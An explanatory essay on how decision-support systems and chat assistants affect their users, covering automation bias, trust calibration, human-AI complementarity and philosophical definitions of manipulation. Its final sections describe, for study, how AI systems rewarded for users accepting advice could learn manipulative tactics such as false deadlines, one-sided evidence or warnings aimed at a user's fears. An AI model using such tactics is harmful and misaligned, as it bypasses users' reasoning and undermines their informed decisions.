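# AI decision support and its users: teaching, over-reliance and manipulation

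## How advice from a machine changes the person who uses it

A decision-support system is software that advises a person, the user, on a decision that the user then makes. Hospitals use such systems to mark suspicious areas on X-rays and to warn of dangerous drug combinations. Banks use them to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and many people now ask chat assistants about their health or money. Whether this arrangement combines the machine's accuracy with a human check on its mistakes depends on the user. More than forty years of research, first on industrial plants and aircraft and later on forecasting and medicine, suggests that users change once they start receiving advice.

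### One decision and what the advice can change

Suppose a family doctor examines a patient with a sore, swollen calf. Her first judgement is that the patient may have strained a muscle. She enters her findings, and the decision support system recommends an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in a deep vein. She weighs this advice against what she has seen and makes her final judgement, either ordering the scan or sending the patient home with painkillers. Some days later she gets feedback, from the scan or from the patient's return with a worse leg.

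In real work, people often don't form their own judgement before seeing the advice, or don't learn afterwards whether they were right. If the recommendation is already on the screen when a doctor opens the record, she may never form a judgement of her own, and nobody can find out later what she would have thought. If she mistakes a clot for a strained muscle, the patient may turn up at a different hospital while she goes on believing her diagnosis was correct.

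The advice most visibly affects whether the doctor orders a scan, but it also affects how sure she feels. If the system had also suggested a strain, her confidence would have risen. That would be justified if the system drew on something she lacked, but not if she and the system had both relied on the same misleading sign.

Over months, a machine's advice can change a doctor's skill. If she reads the recommendation first, she has fewer occasions to work out a diagnosis herself, although good advice could also teach her something. Her willingness to judge without help can change separately. She may keep all her skill but become unwilling to send a patient home before seeing the system's recommendation, or she may lose skill while staying as willing as ever to decide alone. The effects on decisions, skill and willingness can differ, so a system that improves today's decisions may still leave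 its users worse at the job.

### Early warnings from the control room

The worry that automation erodes people's skills is much older than present-day AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) considered what happens when engineers automate an industrial process and leave a human operator to step in if something goes wrong. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and the operator gets the rest. He has to take over when the process is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than usual, but watching a machine gives him no practice. Without use, physical skills deteriorate and knowledge of the process becomes harder to recall. In Bainbridge's account, that knowledge also develops only through use and feedback. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next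 generation would not have those skills.

Watching the computer is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. It is also odd to ask the operator to check the computer's decisions when the company installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator does.

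Most of her paper concerns machines that act by themselves. She wrote only briefly about machines that advise, saying that a person who follows advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions himself, and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She argued from industrial experience and other people's studies and ran no experiment of her own, so the paper gives good reasons to expect a loss of skill but doesn't estimate its size.

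In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three ways the use of automation goes wrong: misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. If an alarm catches every case of a disease found in one patient in a thousand, but also sounds for one healthy patient in a hundred, it will produce about ten false alarms for each true one, and a nurse may reasonably learn to ignore it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance. The term matters to buyers and auditors because it places some of the responsibility for misuse and disuse on people other than the user.

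### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Researchers who study decision support mostly discuss over-reliance, or following the system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance, or rejecting the advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and following only the right advice. A doctor who accepts every recommendation will look excellent as long as the system is right, and only cases where it is wrong will show that she was not telling right advice from wrong.

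| What the system does | What the user does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gives right advice | Follows it | Correct decision |
| Gives right advice | Rejects it | Under-reliance |
| Gives wrong advice | Follows it | Over-reliance (error of commission) |
| Gives wrong advice | Rejects it | The user catches the system's mistake |
| Gives no warning where one was due | Misses the problem | Error of omission |

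The two errors named in the table come from research on automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described it as using automated cues as a mental shortcut, "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A doctor commits an error of commission when she prescribes a drug that the system wrongly recommends, although a test result on the same screen rules it out. She commits an error of omission when the system fails to warn of a drug interaction and she therefore assumes there is none.

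Over-reliance is an outcome researchers can count, and automation bias is one explanation for it. If a doctor follows wrong advice when all the evidence available to her supports it, she has made a mistake, but hardly a biased one. To demonstrate bias, researchers need cases where users have better evidence in front of them and know it is better.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions on what to press. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students who had the aid knew that it could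 fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

Students who had the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed (59% accuracy), while students without it overlooked 0.18 of the same events (97%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Overall, though, they gave more correct responses than the unaided students, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7.

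The two results are consistent when the events are split by whether the aid was right. Aided students gave about eleven more correct responses than the others on the 88 events the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer on the twelve it got wrong. On average, each failure therefore lost roughly four times as many correct responses as each correct prompt gained. If the aid had failed on a fifth of the events, its benefit would have been close to zero, assuming the students still treated it the same way. With a visibly worse aid, they might have been more careful. Anyone assessing an aid for a cockpit or a clinic would need to redo this calculation, because a single missed event there can outweigh many small gains.

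These were students with a few minutes of practice and little at stake, but pilots seem to be prone to the same errors. Skitka reported that a companion study also found automation bias in two-person crews of pilots. In another study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

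Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Having a partner made no difference to either kind of error. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference either, and telling students that they must check every instruction had no reliable effect. Explaining the two errors and how to avoid them did help. Students who received the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The explanation did not reduce errors of omission, probably because a missing warning, unlike a wrong instruction, gives the user no cue to check.

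### Trust and reliance

In the first experiment, the aided students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Even though they underestimated the aid, they repeatedly made errors by following it.

The puzzle is easier to explain if trust is kept separate from reliance, as Lee and See recommended in *Trust in automation*. They defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. In their model, beliefs about the machine shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it. Whether the person acts on that intention also depends on circumstances such as her workload, the time she has and her confidence in her own ability. A doctor with a full waiting room may accept advice she half distrusts because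 checking it would take ten minutes. Another may trust the system but not use it because opening it is a nuisance. Skitka's data point in a similar direction, since students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

An evaluator cannot use a questionnaire about trust in place of a record of what users did. More trust is also not always better. Lee and See used the word calibration for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted their navigation system too much. It malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little and rejected ones that could have helped them. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the machine's capability. A user with poor resolution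 trusts a good system and a mediocre one about equally.

### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) traced one cause in five studies with about 2,400 participants. In the first study, participants played a university admissions officer and used application data to forecast how well real business students had done. Some first made 15 practice forecasts. After each one, they saw the true result along with their own forecast, a statistical model's forecast, or both. The others had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus over ten further rounds, at a dollar for each forecast that came close enough.

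In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model outperformed the human forecasters. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. They gave the example of driving, where most people shrug off a bad detour they chose themselves, but many would stop following a navigation device that had sent them the same way.

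By contrast, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Participants made estimates about a picture, or forecast how popular songs would be and who would be attracted to whom. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

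These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants had to use either the model or their own judgement for all ten rounds, whereas a doctor can accept or reject each recommendation. The model's errors were also easy to see, because the true result followed every practice forecast. Many users of decision support get no such feedback, and errors they never discover cannot put them off. So the same doctor might rely on a system too much, following it uncritically for months, and then too little, dropping it after one embarrassing mistake.

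### What language models changed

Each system in these experiments handled one kind of task and produced a number, an alarm or a short instruction. Chat assistants run on language models, which are AI systems that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. A language model can advise on almost any subject, give fluent reasons that fit what the user has said, and reply to objections.

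Users have more trouble judging how much to trust a machine that does many different things. Lee and See pointed out that a person can trust a machine as a whole or trust one of its functions. A pilot may learn over the years which cockpit alarms deserve attention. Someone who asks a chat assistant about a tax form one day and a rash the next has no track record for either subject, and may trust the answer about the rash because she came to trust the assistant on the tax form.

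The reasons a machine gives for its advice can mislead users as well as teach them. The students in Skitka's experiment could see that a bare instruction contradicted a gauge, but a wrong recommendation that comes with a plausible explanation may also explain away the contrary evidence. The doctor assessing the swollen calf might read that early clots often lack a certain symptom, and unless she knows the subject, she cannot tell whether this is true. If it is, she has learned something that no alarm could have taught her.

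The wording of software's advice influenced users before language models existed. Lee and See described research in which software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, while "Perhaps you should do this" tended to appeal to submissive ones. Designers once had to choose such phrases in advance, but a language model can vary them between users and between replies without anyone having chosen the wording.

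Finally, dialogue makes it harder to separate the user's first judgement, the advice and the final judgement. A doctor who types "probably a strained muscle, anything else to consider?" has put her first judgement into the question. If the answer agrees with her, she cannot easily tell whether it is an independent assessment or a repetition of her own view. If she objects to the answer, the system may change it to match her view or produce further arguments, and she may go through several such rounds before reaching her final judgement. An auditor who wants to know how the advice affected her decision would need a record of what she thought before she started typing.

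## Deciding whether the user should see the advice at all

The automated aid in Skitka's first experiment helped the students, but a machine that simply followed the aid's instructions would have scored almost as well as they did.

Complementarity, where user and system together are more accurate than either alone, is hard to achieve. A user who follows every recommendation is only as accurate as the system, and one who rejects every recommendation is only as accurate as she was without it. To be more accurate than the system, she has to overrule it sometimes and be right more often than it is in those cases. But a user who is worse at the task than the system will often be bad at spotting its mistakes.

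### What pairs have achieved on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations to combine results from different tasks. Pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23, a small effect (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

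Results varied a great deal around that average, and much depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The pair beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows both patterns with the same interface and the same pool of participants. The AI was right 73% of the time both in spotting fake hotel reviews and in classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pair 69%, so the AI did better alone. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%, so adding the AI helped. The researchers' hypothesis is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

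The kind of task also mattered. Pairs lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose between fixed options, which made up about 85% of the comparisons. They gained 0.19 on tasks where people created text, images or other content, but that gain is based on only 34 comparisons and could be chance. Showing users explanations or the AI's confidence made no detectable difference on average.

Most of those systems predate the spread of chat assistants. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, pairs beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those the pairs fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the exact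 figures deserve some caution, but the pattern matches the earlier one on an almost entirely different set of studies. Most published trials of generative AI don't test the AI alone, so they show that a tool helps its users but can't show whether the users improve on what the tool would do without them.

### Evidence the user already has

Part of the explanation is that the doctor typed in the findings the system uses, so when it agrees with her about the swollen calf, some of that agreement comes from her own evidence.

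*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much a second source can add. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A single flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. If the two judge from unrelated evidence, flags from both raise it to 83.1%. But if both have read the same X-ray in the same way, the second flag adds nothing and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats the flags as independent in the second case will think the patient is 83% likely to have the disease, and may start treating someone who is probably healthy.

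Counting shared evidence twice in this way is called correlation neglect. Economists have documented it in laboratory experiments and in financial decisions. Amin and colleagues also cite a study in which radiologists' diagnoses got worse in some circumstances when they saw an AI's predictions.

Amin and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of ways to score decisions, the benefit of advice equals what a perfect reasoner could gain from it beyond what she already knew, minus the loss from how the actual user handles it. A perfect reasoner never loses by seeing advice, because she can always ignore it. Real users do worse with advice when the loss from mishandling it is greater than the possible gain from the new information. Knowing a system's accuracy is not enough to determine either quantity, since the system may have become more accurate by getting better at things the user already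 knew.

### A model with three regions

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a model of yes-or-no decisions. Each case has a set of cues, each of which points towards the right answer on average but can mislead. The user sees some of the cues and the system sees some. A party's capability is how informative its cues are when taken together, and overlap is the share of the system's cues that the user also sees.

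Two further quantities, awareness and trust, describe the user's behaviour. Awareness runs from 0, for a user who ignores the overlap, to 1, for one who allows for it fully. Trust multiplies the weight she gives to the system's evidence. When trust is 1, she gives the evidence the full weight that her view of the overlap calls for, and when trust is below 1, she gives it less. She then adds the weighted evidence to her own and picks the answer that the total supports.

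Write H for the user's capability, A for the system's, L for overlap and T for trust. A user who ignores overlap is then right with probability

Φ(r), where r = (H + T·A) / √(2 · (H + T²·A + 2·T·L·A)).

Φ(r) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below r, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84.1%. The top of the fraction is how strongly the combined evidence supports the right answer on average, and the bottom is how much that support varies from case to case. The last term under the root is the extra variation caused by double counting. When a shared cue is misleading, it misleads the user once through her own judgement and again through the advice.

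Suppose the user has capability 2, the system has capability 1, and trust is 1. Each alone is right with probability Φ(√(capability/2)), which is 84.1% for the user and 76.0% for the system. At an overlap of 0.1, r is 3/√6.4, or about 1.19. At an overlap of 0.9, it is 3/√9.6, or about 0.97.

| | Overlap 0.1 | Overlap 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| User alone | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| System alone | 76.0% | 76.0% |
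| User with advice, ignoring overlap | 88.2% | 83.4% |
| User with advice, allowing fully for overlap | 88.2% | 84.2% |

With little overlap, a system clearly worse than the user still adds four points to her accuracy. With high overlap, the same system causes about eight extra mistakes in a thousand decisions. Nearly all of the difference between the columns comes from how little new information the system provides when overlap is high. Even a user who allowed perfectly for the overlap, giving the advice about a sixth of its full weight, would gain only a fraction of a point over her unaided accuracy. Double counting does more harm when she also overrates the system. With trust of 3 and an overlap of 0.9, the formula gives 80.9%.

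For a user who ignores overlap, Kong and colleagues divide the possible situations into three regions. In the impairment region the user does best alone, in the complementarity region she does best with the advice, and in the automation region the system does best alone. Two levels of system capability mark the borders:

- Below H·(T + 2L − 2)/T, the advice makes the user worse.
- Above H·(2T − 1 + √((2T − 1)² + 8·T·L))/(4·T·L), the system alone beats the pair.

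For the user in the example, at an overlap of 0.9, the borders are at capabilities of 1.6 and about 2.15. Showing the advice is then the best choice only if the system alone is right between 81.4% and 85.0% of the time, a narrow band around the user's own 84.1%. At an overlap of 0.1 there is no impairment region, and the system would have to be right about 99% of the time before the user became a hindrance.

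Inside the impairment region, a more accurate system can also lower the accuracy of the user and system as a pair. At an overlap of 0.9, raising the system's own accuracy from 62% to 70% lowers the pair's from 83.5% to 83.1%, because the user counts more evidence twice. Distrust protects the user there, but it also wastes good advice, so a user who discounts a strong system falls behind it sooner. The best level of trust therefore depends on the system and the task, and is not always 1.

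### What users did on ChatBench

Kong and colleagues tested the model on existing data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). That study recruited workers on the online platform Prolific to answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, taken from a standard test for language models. Each worker answered some questions alone and others while chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Half of the workers, chosen at random, had to give their own answer before opening the chat. Workers earned ten cents for each correct answer.

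The released data cover 643 workers. Kong and colleagues analysed only cases where the worker answered both before and after the chat and the assistant made a definite recommendation, which left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61.2% before the chat to 82.4% after it. Yet workers gave the assistant's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that a perfect reasoner would have given it (an estimated trust of 0.285).

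Workers using GPT-4o gave the right final answer 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o's own recommendations, which puts GPT-4o in the automation region. Workers gave a wrong final answer on 89 questions where GPT-4o was right, and a right one on 51 where it was wrong. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they switched to its answer about 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose between the two answers using the worker's stated confidence and GPT-4o's record on that question followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and gained 2.6 points.

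Workers erred more by under-using the advice than by over-relying on it. The main estimates of overlap were low, 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so workers had little shared evidence to count twice. At the level of trust they showed, the model predicts harm only when overlap exceeds about 0.86. Workers still often ended with a wrong answer when the assistant was wrong. The published figures imply that GPT-4o made about 135 wrong recommendations and that workers answered wrongly on about 84 of them, though they might have got many of those wrong without help.

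The case for more trust also does not hold for the weaker assistant, Llama. Workers with Llama were right 79.5% of the time and Llama's recommendations were right 78.7% of the time, a gap too small to show which was more accurate. The simulated rule would have made those workers 1.4 points less accurate. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers did better than the rule because they could read the reply and judge its reasoning. The estimate of trust is also weaker because the benchmark weight depends on how often the assistant got each question right over about 50 attempts, while a worker saw a single conversation. Some of what looks like distrust may come from workers not knowing when the assistant was reliable.

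Part of the shortfall arose because some workers never received good advice. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the worker finished with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right when given the full text. GPT-4o had given the worker the right answer in only 36% of them. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the worker had asked a related question or left out something essential. Kong and colleagues excluded conversations without a clear recommendation, so their figures for trust provide little evidence about this problem. The problem also complicates any plan to let the assistant work alone, because someone still has to ask it the question.

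### Withhold, show, automate or retrain

Under the model, advice that makes users less accurate should be withheld until the system improves. If the user and system together are more accurate than either alone, users should see the advice. If the system alone is more accurate than the two together, accuracy favours automation, although the law or the need for someone to take responsibility may rule it out, and Bainbridge's warning about operators who get out of practice fully applies. Where a person must keep the decision, the remaining option is to help them use the advice better, for example by changing the interface. Based on the ChatBench figures, that would be worth trying with GPT-4o, but could backfire with Llama if it only raised users' trust in all its advice.

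A developer can also train the system to supply what users lack. In the worked example, cutting overlap from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the pair's accuracy from 83.4% to 88.2%, even though the system itself is no more accurate. Kong and colleagues derived this result from the model and did not train such a system. The room for improvement would differ by subject, since they estimated overlap at about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

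Another option is to divide the work so that the system does the parts it does better and the user gets no advice on the rest. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts in advance, too few to draw a conclusion from. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs with some division of labour did better, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

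To find out which region a system is in, a buyer needs a trial that records the user's answer without advice, the system's answer, the user's answer with advice, and the correct answer for each case. Comparing the three accuracies directly is safer than calculating them from the formula, because the model assumes two possible answers that are equally likely beforehand, evidence that follows a bell curve, and a user who only adds up weighted evidence. ChatBench questions had four options, and the formula would have put GPT-4o at 84% instead of its actual 88.4%. Kong and colleagues could rule out that workers ignored overlap completely, but two methods of estimating awareness gave 0.3 and 1. The methods also gave different estimates of overlap, which the alternative method put at 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama.

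The assumption of equally likely answers matters most in medicine, where the disease is usually rare. Kong and colleagues show that, for a user who ignores overlap, unequal odds can only enlarge the impairment and automation regions. A hospital that tests a system on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients may therefore conclude that doctors should see its advice, when on the ward the doctors would do better without it or the system would do better alone.

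## Telling explanation from manipulation

Once a hospital decides to show its doctors a system's advice, someone has to design the message that presents it. Some messages help a doctor judge whether the advice is right, while others mainly make her more likely to agree.

Consider again the doctor examining the swollen calf, and assume the system is right that the patient needs an ultrasound scan. Its designers could present the recommendation in any of these ways:

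- A balanced list shows what points to a clot (one calf is much thicker than the other, and the patient took a long flight last week) and what points away from it (he twisted the leg playing football).
- A pre-ticked box puts the scan on the order form, and the doctor has to untick it if she disagrees.
- A one-sided list shows the swelling and the flight but leaves out the football.
- A false deadline tells her to order within ten minutes, although a scan later that day would do just as well.
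- A lawsuit warning reminds her that patients sue over missed clots. Her colleagues don't get this message. She gets it because the system's records show that she orders more tests whenever someone mentions legal trouble.

The doctor orders the scan in every case, and the patient benefits. Most people would still object to some of these messages, but philosophers disagree about which ones are manipulative and why.

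### Hidden influence, faulty states of mind and indifference

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A persuader openly offers reasons or incentives, and a coercer leaves only one acceptable option, but in both cases the person being influenced knows what is happening. A manipulator interferes with someone's decision without their noticing, usually by exploiting a weakness in how people decide, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily. This can be done without lying. Susser and colleagues worry most about influence aimed at one person's particular weakness, although they count untargeted hidden influence as manipulation too. Computer scientists still use similar definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which describes an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation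 as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

People rarely know exactly why a message influences them, so this definition must limit what counts as hidden. Susser and colleagues look at the assumptions that people can normally rely on. Smokers who see a graphic health warning on a cigarette packet understand roughly who put it there and why. If they later learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print it, hoping that smokers would drink instead, they would rightly feel manipulated by the same picture.

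The doctor makes similar assumptions. She expects a list of findings to include those that count against the advice, and a deadline to reflect the patient's condition, so the one-sided list and the false deadline both influence her covertly. The lawsuit warning does too, because she doesn't know that the software selected it for her. The pre-ticked box is harder to classify. Susser and colleagues discuss Uber's practice of lining up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, which exploits people's need for time to decide. They do not consider it clearly manipulative, because drivers probably understand what is happening. A doctor can likewise see that the box is already ticked.

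Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, focuses instead on the manipulator's intent. He argues that a manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that he himself regards as less than ideal for her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Noggle holds that a belief falls short of the ideal if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation. Attention falls short if a person dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The designers of the false deadline want the doctor to believe something they know is untrue. The one-sided list gives her true beliefs about the swelling and the flight, but also the false belief that nothing counts against a clot. The lawsuit warning draws her attention to her own legal position when she should be thinking about the patient's leg.

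Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation can happen in full view. He describes a woman in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how advertisers target her and what they stand to gain, and she tries to ignore the advertisements, but she still begins to doubt whether she should remain childless. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, whether the designers manipulated a doctor with the lawsuit warning depends on whether she was alert enough to see through it. A hospital that accepted that manipulation must be hidden might train its doctors to spot such messages and leave the software as it is.

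Klenk defines acting manipulatively as aiming to get another person to do, think or feel something while disregarding whether the method shows them any reasons for it. He first called this disregard "carelessness". He now calls it "indifference" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the earlier word misleadingly suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan with great care.

Under this definition, whether a message is manipulative depends on why the designers chose it. If they pre-ticked the box because that produced the most scans, they acted manipulatively, even though the doctor can see the tick. They would also have acted manipulatively if they had tried all five messages and chosen the balanced list only because it produced the most scans, even though that list gives the doctor exactly the information she needs. This makes the definition hard to apply to a single screen,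 but it gives an auditor a good reason to ask for records of how a company chose its wording.

The table sets out how each definition applies to the five messages, with "yes" meaning manipulative.

| Message | Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Noggle: faulty states of mind | Klenk: indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced list | No | No | No, if the designers chose it to show reasons |
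| Pre-ticked box | Probably not, if its purpose is clear | No, unless it is meant to look like a clinical finding | Yes, if they chose it only to get more scans |
| One-sided list | Yes | Yes | Depends on the designers' motive |
| False deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lawsuit warning | Yes, while she doesn't know why she sees it | Yes, if the designers think her fear is out of place | Yes, if they chose it because it works on her |

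The false deadline is manipulation under all three definitions, and they nearly agree on the lawsuit warning. They differ most over the box and the one-sided list. A designer who sincerely believes in the scan and lists every real reason for it may not be manipulating the doctor by Klenk's definition, since he does care about showing her reasons for what he recommends. He would still be withholding the fact most likely to change her mind, so Klenk's test is too lenient for a list presented as a summary of a patient's record.

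An alert that reappears every time a doctor dismisses it is a form of nagging, which people commonly call manipulative even when it involves no falsehood or concealment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such cases led some philosophers to recognise pressure, short of coercion, as another form of manipulation. Noggle has since proposed that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. A doctor does this when she orders a scan she thinks is pointless to stop the alert.

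### When nobody chose the message

Each of these definitions was written with a human manipulator in mind, and Susser and colleagues require that someone intends the influence to be hidden. But perhaps nobody at the company thought of frightening this doctor. The software may have tried hundreds of messages on thousands of users and kept those that led to the most scans.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four marks of manipulation that might apply to such software: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. If the developers reward it whenever a doctor accepts its advice, all five messages can earn a reward, and the most effective one earns the most. This incentive does not prove manipulation, because the system may never learn to exploit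 it. Manipulation can also occur without such an incentive, because language models learn from text written by people, some of it manipulative, and can imitate it.

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean only that a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They don't claim that it has a mind, and they hold its designers responsible either way. They discuss looking for intent by checking whether the system adapts to keep its influence. If the doctor stops responding to lawsuit warnings and the software switches to false deadlines, that would be evidence of intent in this sense. The pre-ticked box would not be evidence of it, because everyone sees the box in the same form.

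Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as a matter of degree. It is low for the balanced list and the visible tick, and higher for the other three messages. It is hard to measure, because a doctor may misunderstand how the software works, and asking whether it influenced her may prompt her to say yes. To assess harm, an auditor has to compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened. In this example, the patient is better off with the scan, so any harm must be to the doctor's judgement or her freedom to decide for herself.

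Philosophers have proposed several answers to whether software can be manipulative when nobody designed it to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the view that manipulation requires no intention, and the view that such software only does something similar to manipulation. A third answer is to call the software manipulative if its designers did not take enough care to prevent this kind of influence. This answer is the most useful to a hospital, because it makes the people who set up the trial of messages responsible for checking what the software learned from it.

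### Nudges, hypernudges and boosts

The pre-ticked box is a nudge, a term from the behavioural economist Thaler and the legal scholar Sunstein. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do, without removing options or significantly changing their economic incentives. One example is placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. Another, from Carroll and colleagues, is registering people as organ donors unless they opt out, which greatly increases registrations, partly because changing a default takes effort.

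Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness, and they think most of the nudges that Thaler and Sunstein recommend are not manipulative. Nutrition labels, for example, give shoppers information for a purpose everyone understands. Susser and colleagues are less sure about a Minnesota campaign that told citizens that 90% of them paid their taxes, to get the others to pay. The figure was true, but depending on how the state presented it, people may not have realised what it was for.

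Most nudges are the same for everyone. The legal scholar Yeung called nudges "hypernudges" when they draw on large amounts of data about the people they influence. According to Susser and colleagues, hypernudges are much harder to resist because they are hidden and aimed precisely at an individual's weaknesses. The lawsuit warning fits this description. A reviewer who opened the system on her own account might never see the warning, because the system has no record of her reacting to legal threats.

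Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, contrast nudges with boosts, which build people's competence to make their own decisions. One of their standard examples is teaching people to turn probabilities into counts. Many people find it hard to see why a single flag in the previous section's medical example meant only a 6.5% chance of disease. It is easier to see if they picture 100,000 people, of whom 100 are sick. 70 of the sick people and 999 of the healthy ones get a flag. A doctor who learns this method can use it for any test, including one the system doesn't cover.

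One can tell a nudge from a boost by asking what should happen when it is taken away. Without the tick on the form, the doctor would probably go back to ordering as many scans as before, whereas a skill should stay with her for some time. Boosts are also harder to use covertly, because the doctor has to take part in the learning. This is also a practical drawback, since learning takes time and motivation, and a nudge requires neither from her.

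### If no presentation is neutral

Defenders of nudges often answer the charge of manipulation by saying that designers cannot avoid influencing people. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% survive an operation or that 10% die, and some evidence suggests that more patients choose the operation when they hear the survival figure. Even if she gives both figures, she has to say one first. Defenders conclude that she does nothing wrong by deliberately choosing the order that favours the better decision.

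The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example. Jones is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview and cannot help bumping into other passengers. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable does not excuse him for bumping his rival on purpose.

The argument that influence is unavoidable also applies much better to some of the five messages than to others. A designer has to start the box on an order form either ticked or empty, and an empty box favours sending the patient home. The designer can defend the tick if most patients with these findings need a scan and the doctor can easily remove it. Designers also have to choose which findings to list, because no screen can show everything in a patient's record. They can apply the same standard of importance to findings for and against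 a clot, which would keep the football injury on the list. But designers don't have to invent a deadline or search a doctor's history for her fears.

### If the advice is right

A company might also admit that it steers doctors but argue that this is harmless because the scan is the right decision. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of harm that this defence conflates. Outcome harm occurs if manipulation changes someone's beliefs or actions to her disadvantage. Process harm is the attempt to bypass her reasoning, which they count as harm even if nothing bad follows. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

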